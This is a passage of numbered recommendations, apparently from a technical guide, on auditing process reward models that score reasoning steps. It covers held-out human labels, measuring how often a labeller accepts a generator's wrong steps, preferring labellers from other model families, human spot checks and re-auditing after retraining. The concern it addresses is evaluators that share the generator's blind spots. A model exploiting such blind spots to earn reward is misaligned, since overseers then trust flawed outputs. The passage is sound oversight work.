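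2. Keep a human-labelled test set apart from training, and include solutions by the current generator. Pisano and Navigli, for example, removed MATH test problems from PRM800K because ProcessBench uses the same ones. Report acceptance of wrong steps separately, since overall accuracy can hide it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a PRM for software testing on a separate human-verified set and reports 77.1% accuracy, 80.8% precision and 78.6% recall. If the last two refer to correct steps, the PRM accepted about 25% of the wrong ones. If an evaluator mainly misses flaws in right-answer solutions, spend the budget on human labels or planted errors, because more rollouts won't help.

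3. Measure shared errors by giving each candidate labeller the generator's wrong steps from a human-labelled set, and compare its acceptance rate with its rate on other generators' wrong steps. The label-free lower bound can rule out a pair of models early but can't clear one. Drop a labeller that accepts many of this generator's mistakes, even if its overall accuracy is high.

4. Choose the labellers that accept the fewest of the generator's wrong steps without rejecting too many correct ones, and let a program check whatever it can. When two candidates are about equally good, take the one from another family. A clearly lower acceptance rate for the related model would reverse that choice. If a trained evaluator still favours its relatives' mistakes, the three-factor test can show whether to replace the labeller or the base model.

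5. Have people check at least 300 random steps that every model accepts. If they find no errors, the rate is probably below 1%, and the developer can decide whether that is low enough for the intended use. A few unrelated errors call for a larger sample. Several errors of the same kind mean that the labels need correcting before training, however low the overall rate is.

6. Repeat the checks after the generator is retrained, using its new solutions and giving extra attention to those the evaluator scores highest. Detecting a rise in wrong accepted steps from 3% to 6% with 80% probability takes about 750 random checks in each round. If the rate has risen, stop using the evaluator as a reward until new labels cover the new mistakes.
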